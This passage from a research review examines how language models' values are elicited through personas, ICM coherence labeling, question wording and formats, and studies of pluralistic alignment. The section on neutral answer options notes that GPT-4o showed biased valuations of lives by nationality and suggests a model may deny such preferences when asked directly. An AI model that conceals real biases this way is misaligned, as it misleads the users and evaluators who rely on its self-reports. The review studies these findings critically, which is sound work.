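Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore what they personally thought was right and, separately, what they believed their community expected, even where they disagreed with it. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When language models simulated members of these communities, their answers were closer to the perceived expectations in nearly every culture. So "the values of South Koreans" could mean what South Koreans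 value or what they think other South Koreans value. Each could have its own coherent labeling, and a model may tend to give the second when a developer wanted the first.

The word "majority" creates a smaller problem, because the gold label is a group's most common answer, which may fall short of half. In the YouGov poll on the wealth gap, neither Yes nor No reached half among Republicans, so the claims that a majority of them would say Yes or would say No are both false. A benchmark built this way would still record one of these claims as True.

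### Disagreement inside the group

Naming a persona can make the answer unique again for any question on which the persona's group has a clear majority. This doesn't imply that the group has one value profile.

Yao and colleagues found that, on a survey of basic values, the typical difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A prompt that names only the country therefore leaves out differences nearly as large as the ones it captures. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones, so asking a model to play many individual Koreans wouldn't fully reproduce the missing disagreement.

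One way to reduce disagreement within a group is to use narrower groups. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) divides each country into young, middle-aged and older personas and adds a fourth for the whole population, all built from World Values Survey averages. But young people in the same country also disagree with each other. They could be divided again by region or religion, and seeking a coherent answer gives no reason to stop at any particular point.

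Even a persona narrow enough to describe one person might not produce a single profile, because people may not rank their values the same way in every situation. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a general questionnaire about their values, then rank the values that mattered to them in specific situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The priorities also depended on the topic. Conformity ranked above self-direction on questions of law and rights, but well below it on questions about how to live one's own life. Some of the poor prediction may be measurement error, since a language model translated the participants' answers into the questionnaire's categories.

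Majorities also have a problem that individuals don't. Return to the town that has to choose between a hospital, a school and a tax cut, and suppose its residents belong to three groups of equal size:

- the first prefers the hospital to the school and the school to the tax cut;
- the second prefers the school to the tax cut and the tax cut to the hospital;
- the third prefers the tax cut to the hospital and the hospital to the school.

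Two thirds of residents prefer the hospital to the school, two thirds prefer the school to the tax cut, and two thirds prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Every resident has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described this possibility in the eighteenth century.

Gold labels for what most residents of this town prefer would include the cycle. If a developer had added transitivity to ICM's consistency rules, the search would have to reject these correct labels, because transitivity is a sensible rule for one person's preferences but not for a majority's. The same doubt applies to the reasoning behind ICM with personas. A person's view on one issue does limit their likely views on others, but different people can make up the majority on each question.

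### One person under two personas

People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose Ana is a Republican and a nurse, and that surveys of both groups give the following invented results.

| Question | Most Republicans | Most nurses | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government do more to reduce inequality? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should the government spend more on hospitals? | No | Yes | Yes |
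| Should border controls be stricter? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should unions have more power? | No | Yes | No |

Suppose ICM works perfectly and recovers the first two columns. They don't contradict each other, because one is about Republicans and the other is about nurses. But an assistant that has to help Ana can't use both, and each matches her on only two of the four questions, which is no better than flipping a coin. Choosing between these consistent labelings now means choosing between personas, and ICM can't do that because the persona is part of its input.

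A combined persona, "Republican nurse", doesn't solve this, because it describes a third group whose answers can't be worked out from those of Republicans and nurses. Suppose 100 Republicans and 100 nurses answer the question about inequality, with 20 people in both groups, and that 40 of the Republicans and 60 of the nurses say Yes and the rest say No. These results are consistent with all 20 Republican nurses saying Yes, which would leave the other Republicans split 20 Yes to 60 No and the other nurses 40 to 40. They are also consistent with all 20 saying No, which would leave the other Republicans split 40 to 40 and the other nurses 60 Yes to 20 No.

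A model might still predict well if its training data included enough text from Republican nurses. Otherwise it has to predict from how the two identities usually combine, and Ana's own views may differ from that prediction.

Describing Ana's values would probably help more than describing the groups she belongs to. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), descriptions of a person's values predicted survey answers more accurately than descriptions of age, gender, education or nationality. Once the prompt included the values, adding nationality made only a modest difference. But someone would first have to learn Ana's values, most easily by asking her.

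### A preference direction that personas share

The model may have one set of preferences underneath all its personas. If so, elicitation could target those preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They looked for preferences in the activations of two chat models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

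1. They offered a model pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a short story, and recorded which task it chose.
2. From many such choices, they estimated a utility for each task.
3. They trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. Such a probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction among the activations.
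4. They repeated the choices with personas in the prompt and applied the same probe.

The personas included a mathematician who dislikes tasks without a definite answer, a slacker who avoids effort, and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. On Gemma, the evil persona's utilities had a weak negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the Assistant, the character the model plays by default. When a probe trained on the Assistant was used to predict the evil persona's utilities, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the actual ones. If the probe had simply repeated the Assistant's preferences, that correlation would have been about −0.15.

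So the probe had picked up something that changed with the persona, even though the tasks were the same. The researchers tested every pairing of seven personas, including the Assistant, and a probe trained on one persona always predicted another's preferences better than the similarity between the two could explain.

Adding the direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other, or doing the reverse, also changed what Gemma chose. The probability that the evil persona would choose a given task ranged from about 6% to 94%, and the intervention could even make that persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

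None of this requires the personas to have the same preferences. Suppose the Assistant gives a mathematics problem a utility of 2 and a threatening letter −3, while the evil persona gives them −1 and 4. One probe could predict all four utilities correctly. The personas would then share a representation of how much the current persona wants to do a task, but they would still rank the two tasks in opposite orders. Averaging their utilities would give each task 0.5, a tie that matches neither persona's preferences.

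Gilg and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences underlie those of the other personas. If so, a probe trained on any persona should err toward the Assistant's preferences, but the errors were mainly toward those of the training persona. After the researchers controlled for the preferences of the persona under test, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's preferences, the correlation with the Assistant was second to that with the mathematician and about level with those for two other personas. This is evidence against the Assistant's preferences underlying the others, though it doesn't rule out every other candidate for that role.

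The shared direction has limits. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, instead of describing a character in the prompt, almost nothing transferred between the sadist and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 one way and 0.05 the other. The steering that worked on Gemma didn't work on Qwen. The abstract on the ICML 2026 conference page for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the later version claims only that some preference information transfers. The researchers add that several directions track the model's preferences, and that they claim to have found one of them.

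Most of the experiments test which tasks a chat model picks, rather than how a base model labels survey questions. In the experiment closest to survey labeling, Gilg and colleagues turned OpinionQA items into political statements and applied the probe while the model played a Democrat or a Republican. Changing the party reversed which side's statements scored higher on Qwen, but the effect on Gemma was lopsided, with no clean reversal.

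Leaving the persona out doesn't avoid the problem either, because a chat model given no persona answers almost as the Assistant would. Gemma's utilities when the prompt named no persona had a correlation of 0.975 with its utilities when the prompt said only that it was a helpful assistant.

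## How wording and question format change the answer

A developer who has settled on a persona still has to word the question. "Should the government do more to reduce inequality?" could become "Ought the government to do more to reduce inequality?", with No listed before Yes. Changes like these don't alter the question's meaning, so they shouldn't affect the answer.

Changes in format are harder to judge. A model could rank equality against economic freedom in the abstract, choose between two city budgets, estimate how much tax someone would pay to reduce inequality, or write an essay on the subject. These tasks draw on the same values but may not measure the same thing, and people's answers to them can differ too.

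The task description can also change which concept the labels measure. If the question changes from which policy is more popular to which is fairer, some labels should change. So a different answer counts against a method only when the question means the same thing in both prompts.

### Option order and rating scales

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They listed the options either from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or in reverse, and asked for either the option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of these changes often exceeded the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114.

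That benchmark makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is, because national averages differ less than individuals do. The study also doesn't measure how much the same changes would shift people's answers. But the order of the options has nothing to do with anyone's values, so a shift this large is a problem for any method that infers a value profile from the answers.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five assistants then rated the letters. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points made a statistically significant difference on five of the six dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side affected the ratings on three dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also affected three, and produced the largest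 shifts.

Some of these changes are less trivial than others. Asking for reasons gives a model more room to work out its answer, so the rating it gives with reasons may be better. The assistants also rated letters differently in the roles of hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. Khan and colleagues think these roles shouldn't lead to different views of a letter's quality, but a coach and a manager could reasonably want different things from a letter.

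The wording of a persona prompt also affects how closely a model's answers match people's. When the assistants used a prompt from earlier research to answer on behalf of a country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from one another. With a prompt that software had tuned on half the questions, the ratio was 1.94. Part of the remaining gap may come from how it is measured, since a model picks one option while a country's figure presumably averages many people's answers.

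### The case for a single utility function

If answers depended mostly on wording, a model's choices wouldn't fit together well. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that they fit together better as models get larger. They gave 23 chat models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. For each model, they then looked for utilities that could explain the choices. In their statistical model, the probability of choosing x over y is

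P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

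Two further results are harder to attribute to a single question format. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. They also varied the wording for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabeling the options and putting long software logs before the questions. The utilities remained strongly correlated across these variations.

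Preferences that survive translation into Arabic and Korean can't be mere noise. But a strong correlation still leaves room for many reversals. If the utilities from two wordings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs that both wordings put in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation of 0.95, about one pair in ten changes order, mostly pairs whose utilities are close. Easy comparisons keep the correlation high, since a model is unlikely to rank an asteroid impact above a kayak under any wording.

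Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders of the options, which removes one of the effects that Khan and colleagues measured. They have good reason to do this, because some models always choose "A" when they have no clear preference, and averaging turns those answers into a 50–50 split. Averaging also makes the fitted utilities more accurate, as we would expect if always choosing "A" reflects indifference.

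ICM's asymmetry rule is a weaker safeguard than averaging. It catches a model that labels everything True, but ICM's repair step will usually pick a winner where averaging would record a tie.

### What happens when a model may decline to choose

*Utility Engineering* is best known for finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries using two rating scales. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale.

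They conclude that the model constructs its answers in response to the format. Alternatively, the neutral option may hide a real bias by offering a safe answer to assistants trained to avoid offensive statements. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. The experiment shows that the format determines whether a ranking appears, but not which format represents the model more faithfully.

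The wording of the original question is also open to criticism because it asks which of two pieces of news implies a better world, not whom to save. News that someone in Norway has recovered from malaria also implies that someone there had malaria, which is worrying in a way that the same news from Nigeria isn't. A person who valued both lives equally could therefore prefer the Nigerian news. In online discussion of the paper, a critic reported finding much weaker preferences between nationalities after rerunning part of the experiment with a prompt specifying who would die under each option. The paper's first author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, but maintained that their utilities are meaningful.

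Arctotherium's follow-up, *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, compares the value that newer models place on different groups' lives. Its method is similar to the original one, so it can show whether the biases appear in other models but not whether they persist when the question format changes.

ICM normally offers no neutral option, so a nearly indifferent model still has to produce a label, and the finished labeling looks the same as one based on firm preferences.

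### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how allowing neutral answers affects the match between the values a model states and the choices it makes. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, two at a time. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favors some of these values over others. They ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In some setups, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

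| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The second row suggests that models do have some firm priorities, and that forced choices between abstract values hide them among arbitrary answers. In the third row, a correlation near zero can mean that hardly any preferences are left to compare, not that the model's choices contradict its stated values. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and many models gave little else. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model gives a neutral answer to 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, and connecting all 16 values in one ranking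 takes at least 15.

The study also only partly supports the claim that larger models are more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had better-matched rankings in the second setup, with a correlation of 0.58, but the other two setups showed no significant relationship.

In a final experiment, Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. Apparently, a model needs more than a list of priorities to apply them in a particular case.

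### One price for each item

When the answers are amounts of money, we can say exactly how answers in two formats should be related. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a traveler's or tenant's preferences to a model and asked it two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the second, they gave the model two items with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

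Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay at most $400 for flight X and $480 for flight Y, and that the tickets cost $300 and $360. Buying X would leave the person $100 better off and buying Y $120, so Y's price could rise by $20 before they became indifferent. If the model also answers that Y would have to become $15 cheaper for the person to be indifferent, its two answers differ by $35 and favor different flights.

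Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. They asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They then looked for the set of item values that best fit all the average answers, without assuming anything about how an item's features determine its value. Even so, for every model they could reject the claim that a single set of values explained its answers in all three domains. The remaining error averaged 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

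Most of the clear conflicts were between the two types of question. Depending on the model, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but they clearly favored opposite items in only 2% to 13%. The effect on choices was therefore smaller than on prices. The model with the fewest significant conflicts, Qwen 3.6 27B, also had the largest errors on hotels. Its answers were probably just noisier, which makes a real conflict harder to establish.

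The researchers used only one wording for each type of question, so some of these conflicts could come from the wording rather than the format. They also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever that person buys, and they collected no human answers for comparison. What people say they would pay also depends on framing, and a model that imitates people may have learned their inconsistencies.

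### Coherent in each format but not across formats

The prices also show that coherence within a format can mean little. If we only ask for the most that someone would pay for each item, the answers can't conflict, because each answer can serve as that item's utility. Even prices that a model made up would therefore count as coherent.

Pairwise comparisons are a stricter test, but a model can pass it and still contradict the prices it gives. In the example of the town that has to choose between a hospital, a school and a tax cut, suppose a model picks the hospital over the school, the school over the tax cut, and the hospital over the tax cut. When asked what a typical resident would pay for each, its answers are $40 for the hospital, $60 for the school and $20 for the tax cut. Both sets of answers are transitive, but they rank the hospital and the school in opposite orders.

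ICM could find one contradiction-free labeling for claims of the form "A is better than B" and a conflicting one for claims of the form "A is worth more than B". It could detect the conflict only if it had both sets of claims at once and a rule linking them. Without such a rule, mutual predictability might still make the two labelings more consistent with each other. But the larger set would probably have more influence, so the answer would depend on how many questions the developer had written in each format.

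### Short and long answers from base models

Most of this evidence, including the results from Khan and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues, and Ford and colleagues, comes from models trained to act as assistants. ICM uses base models, which have not been trained to give tactful or neutral replies, so the results may not carry over to ICM.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested the base and assistant versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. For the short format, a model chose one of two actions in each dilemma, and Nair and Wang used these choices to estimate how strongly it favored each of 301 values. For the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its most important values. GPT-4o then identified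 the values in each argument, and earlier values counted as stronger preferences.

The correlation between results from the two formats was very weak for base models and only modestly higher for assistants. Changing the number of arguments also changed the apparent values, especially between 5 arguments and 10 or 20. Consistency was generally lower when the long answers were about public issues, such as crime and technology, rather than everyday dilemmas, which is discouraging for eliciting political preferences.

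The base models' results may reflect the task more than the models' values. Without training in following instructions, a base model may not arrange its arguments in the order requested. The base models' long answers were also less consistent when the researchers sampled the same prompt repeatedly. Such noise limits agreement between the formats. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.9 in the short format and 0.4 in the long one, the expected correlation between the formats is at most √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, even if the underlying values are identical.

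ICM avoids some of these difficulties by asking only for short labels and including examples in the prompt. But Farquhar and colleagues' prompt experiments on Chinchilla showed that wording can still affect base models.

### Small changes in wording and the winning labeling

ICM could remove or magnify the effect of a wording, because it keeps only the best labeling it finds. In the earlier ten-question example, the all-No labeling scored highest because Group B answered No more reliably (0.95) than Group A answered Yes (0.85).

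Suppose a new wording changes these probabilities to 0.92 for Group A and 0.90 for Group B. With Group A still at 60% of the population, the share of people who answer Yes to any one question rises from 53% to 59%. This is a modest wording effect by polling standards, but it gives all-Yes the higher mutual predictability, so all ten labels in the best labeling change.

If the new wording instead lowered Group A's figure to 0.80 and left Group B's at 0.95, the share answering Yes would fall to 50%, but the best labeling would still be all-No. So we can't predict how much wording affects ICM from how much it affects the model's individual answers, and someone has to run the search with each wording to find out.

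### When the task description changes the question

Suppose a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. One reply gives the dose, and the other only recommends seeing a doctor. A model might reasonably label the first reply more helpful and the second more harmless, and these labels don't conflict because helpfulness and harmlessness are different concepts.

Wen and colleagues' Alpaca prompt asks whether one reply is "more helpful and harmless" than another. Taken literally, the claim is false whichever reply is named first, because neither reply here is better in both respects. If the model treats it as an overall judgment, it has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The prompt gives no weights, so they come from whatever the model learned about how people use such phrases. Adding "honest", as Wen and colleagues did for the chat assistant, introduces a third quality to weigh.

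Labels that barely change when a developer changes the description are not always a good sign, because the method may be ignoring the question. A method that gave the same labels for "more helpful" and "more harmless" would have this problem. Similarly, most of Canavan and colleagues' methods followed political leaning whatever the prompt asked.

### Testing whether a coherence method depends on the prompt

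A fair test would use one base model, one persona and one set of contested questions. It would also include mathematics problems and uncontroversial moral claims, to check whether any instability is specific to contested values. The researchers would then vary the prompt in several ways:

- For wordings that should make no difference, they could use paraphrases, reverse the options, replace True and False with Yes and No, and turn "A is better than B" into "B is worse than A".
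- For different formats, they would state beforehand how the answers ought to be related, as Ford and colleagues did with prices.
- For different task descriptions, they would choose some pairs of replies whose labels ought to change, such as the two replies about the painkiller.

Each wording would need several runs, because runs of the search can disagree even when the prompt is identical. Ten wordings with five random seeds each would give 50 labelings. The main comparison would be between how often two labelings from the same wording agree and how often two from different wordings agree. Agreement of 85% within wordings and 84% across them would mean that wording hardly matters, while 85% and 60% would mean that it matters a great deal. If each labeling marks 70% of items True, two unrelated labelings would agree on 58% of items by chance, so 60% would be barely better than chance.

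When two wordings give different labelings, the researchers could score each labeling under both prompts. If the labeling found with the first wording also scores higher under the second wording than the one found there, the second search failed to find the better labeling. If each labeling scores higher under its own wording, the wording has changed which answer is most coherent.

Researchers should also compare the labels that change after a paraphrase with survey answers from different groups. Changes in no consistent direction would suggest noise. But if a paraphrase moved the labels on taxes, guns and immigration toward the same party, it would have switched the model from one value profile to another, even though the prompt named the same persona. Measuring accuracy against majority labels could miss this switch.

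Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Mahbub and colleagues' stability test compares opposite answers, not paraphrases. The four studies of inconsistency described here vary the wording or format, but they test models' answers directly rather than running ICM. The full test would take a lot of compute, since 50 runs of ICM on a thousand items would use as much as one run on about seven thousand. A first version could use a few hundred items, or replace ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute.

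## Whose preferences the winning labels encode

Many people influence whether ICM labels the claim "The government should do more to reduce inequality" True, though nobody votes on it. Some wrote the training text. Others chose the questions, wording, personas, consistency rules and benchmark, and could have chosen differently.

### Where people's views enter

Nobody controls the training text as a whole, because its writers decide what to post and the company that trains the model decides which of it to use. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that training a model to predict text pushes it to give each answer about as often as that answer appears in the text. So if a base model mirrors any population, it is internet users, weighted toward those who post a lot. One remedy they suggest is to train on more text from the people the model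 is supposed to represent.

The topics researchers choose to ask about affect how liberal or conservative a model appears. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that even generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion, so adding more religious questions could make the same model look more conservative.

The developer writes the task description. A developer who cares more about respect for elders than about candor could ask for respectful replies instead of honest ones, and the search would then rank replies by that description.

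A group gets its own labeling only if the persona list includes a persona for it. The 13 countries that Mahbub and colleagues used don't include the United States, China or India. In the American survey, they left out people who gave their party as "Other", because the group had no consistent definition.

Developers also write the consistency rules, which can affect what the questions measure. Mahbub and colleagues dropped questions with five-point scales because they found no good way to fit answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" into the rules. This removed many of the questions that record how strongly people feel. The labels could have shown that a group barely cares about an issue if a rule had allowed ties or degrees of agreement.

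Finally, whoever builds the benchmark decides what counts as success. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as individual respondents from 12 countries. GPT-4o gave the respondent's own answer 52.8% of the time. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, and always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country would have scored 63.2%, more than any of the 16 models tested. The 63.2% figure is calculated from the test answers themselves, so no real method could count on reaching it. If the benchmark also measured how much answers vary within a country, always giving the country's most common answer would get the lowest possible score for variation, because everyone in a country would get the same answer.

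### Whose opinions assistants reflect

In the best-known early study of this question, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to about 1,500 Pew survey questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. Models trained on human feedback had moved toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. These models are now obsolete, and the study covered only the United States.

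In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight assistants, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, what percentage of answers each option should get on 144 World Values Survey questions. They compared these percentages with survey results from 66 countries and scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. On a question with four ordered options, a score of 0.90 means that the assistant's answers would have to move about a third of a step on average to match the country's, and 0.79 means about two thirds.

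Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers matched much the same countries as those of other models, such as GPT-4. Although DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company, its answers were not especially close to China's. So a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whose opinions a model reflects.

A high score can also be misleading, because some countries are easy to match. Chile scored almost as high as the United States. But when Liu and colleagues averaged the survey answers of all the countries, that average was closer than DeepSeek-R1 to Chile and to most other countries. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close as the average to the United States, and closer than the average to some other developed countries.

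The language of the prompt also matters. With no country named, switching from English to Chinese raised the models' average score for China from 0.812 to 0.837. An English instruction to answer as someone from China raised it by about as much, and doing both raised it to 0.859. Across ten countries, using the local language raised the score in more than 82% of the cases tested. Mahbub and colleagues' example items are in English, including one about Brazilians, so ICM might find a different labeling for Brazil in Portuguese.

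### Whether base models keep more diversity

Liu and colleagues tested only models trained as assistants. ICM's defenders could reply that base models keep more of the variety in human opinion. Mahbub and colleagues give this as a reason for searching with a base model, citing Sorensen and colleagues.

Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers and the survey answers of Americans, Germans and Japanese people, where 0 would be a perfect match. The base model was closer to people than the assistant version in all 18 comparisons. For Gemma 7B and Japan, for example, the distance was 0.33 for the base model and 0.51 for the assistant. But Americans' and Japanese people's answers were only 0.26 apart, which is closer than any base model was to either country. The test also covered only three rich countries.

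Ziaei's results also suggest that assistant training reduces the variety of a model's answers. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, and Ziaei compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers to the same question in the same country. A ratio of 1 would match people. The ratio was 1.22 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 0.59 after the first stage of assistant training, while accuracy rose by less than one point. The base model's answers therefore varied more than people's, but some of the extra variety was probably noise, because random mistakes also spread answers out and the base model's average error was larger than that of every assistant version.

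Ziaei then trained one of these assistants further on survey answers, making it the most accurate model in the study. Its answers had 70% to 87% of the human spread for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria. Its predictions for individual Nigerians had improved, even though its answers for them were almost identical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about training on survey answers, using four small models. At least two of its "base" models already had instruction training, so its results aren't a test of base models in the sense used here.

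*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) explains why studies of this question seem to conflict. Some use what the researchers call emulation, asking a model to answer many times as an individual member of a group and counting the answers. Others use estimation, asking the model directly what percentage of the group would give each answer. The researchers compared the base and assistant versions of three models on 59 Pew questions about economics, for Americans as a whole and for six groups, including Republicans and Protestants. The table shows the average percentage of answers that would have to change to match the survey.

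| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, assistant | Estimation, base | Estimation, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Base models were clearly better at emulation, and assistants were usually somewhat better at estimation. But dividing the answers equally among the four options would have given an error of 27.1, so by this measure the base models barely beat a guess that uses no knowledge of the group. They did much better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses.

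The base models also understated the differences between groups, while the assistants exaggerated them. If two groups really differed by 20 points, the base models would typically have shown a difference of about 14 and the assistants about 40.

So the defenders' claim is partly right. Base models do produce more varied answers, and the variety resembles that of real groups more closely. The trouble is that ICM makes little use of it. With a persona, it predicts a group's most common answer, which is a simple form of estimation. It then keeps only one labeling per persona, which removes any variety within the group that the base model had preserved. (These results also come from fairly small models, since companies don't release the base versions of their most capable ones.)

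A better reason to start from a base model is that assistant training can make one view dominate. The reward model plays a large part in this. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer reply A and 45% prefer reply B. A standard reward model would score A higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. In the usual theory of this training, the odds of A over B are then multiplied by

exp(β × 0.20)

where a larger β means that the training holds the model less closely to its original behavior. If the model started out giving each reply half the time, it would give A 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 10. At β = 50 it would almost never give B.

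In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at answering from the other side when instructed to, even on topics absent from the training data. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view it was supposed to take. Training the models to identify the matching answers restored much of the lost ability, with little change to the side they chose by default.

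Fine-tuning a model on ICM's labels can carry the same risk, because a labeling that follows one value profile throughout is one-sided training data, even though no annotator supplied it. Using the labels as examples in a prompt avoids the problem because the model doesn't change.

### What a group writes, what others write about it and what it tells surveys

A base model could also learn the training text perfectly and still misrepresent a group. Suppose 600 of a country's 1,000 retired farmers support wind turbines near their villages. Only 40 of the 1,000 write about it online, and 30 of those oppose the turbines, because people with a complaint are more likely to write. Journalists cover the protests, so most articles quote farmers who object. A good survey would find about 60% support, but only 25% of the farmers who post are in favor, and someone who read only the articles might think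 hardly any are.

When a model is asked to answer as a retired farmer, it probably relies more on retired farmers' own posts. Articles about retired farmers become more relevant when it is asked what most of them think. People tend to write about what makes a group different. This may be one reason the assistants in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study exaggerated the differences between groups, but the study didn't trace the exaggeration to particular texts.

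Outsiders can also describe a group accurately. Liu and colleagues were surprised by how closely DeepSeek-R1 matched Slovakia and Mongolia. They suggest the model learned about these countries indirectly, from regional media and text in other languages.

Surveys have their own faults. Researchers choose the possible answers, some people refuse to take part, and others give the answer they consider respectable. Survey results also appear online, so a model may have already read the results that a benchmark uses to test it. This would make it look better at inferring a group's values than it is, and the advantage would disappear on a question nobody has asked before.

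Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that text is only a proxy for what people value, especially in regions with little internet access. Their benchmarks can show how well the proxy matches survey answers. Where no survey exists, ICM still returns a labeling, but nobody can tell which of the three sources it resembles.

### Reporting more than one answer

When several labelings are coherent, a developer can report more than the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. This report uses the earlier town's hospital, school and tax cut as the options.

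| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hospital | School | Tax cut |
| 4 | Hospital | Tax cut | School |
| 9 | School | Tax cut | Hospital |
| 4 | Tax cut | Hospital | School |
| 2 | Tax cut | School | Hospital |

All five rankings are coherent. Under Sorensen and colleagues' framework, a model asked how the town should spend the money could reflect the disagreement in three ways.

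A model with *steerable pluralism* gives the answer that fits a specified group or value. It would recommend the school to someone in the third row and the hospital to someone in the first. ICM with personas is a steerable method. Somebody has to decide which groups and values the model may adopt, and broad groups can lead to stereotyping.

A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as the population does. If asked many times for the best option, it would choose the school 39% of the time, the hospital 35% and the tax cut 26%. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to advise a town, which could get a different recommendation each time it asked. The model would also express harmful opinions as often as the population does.

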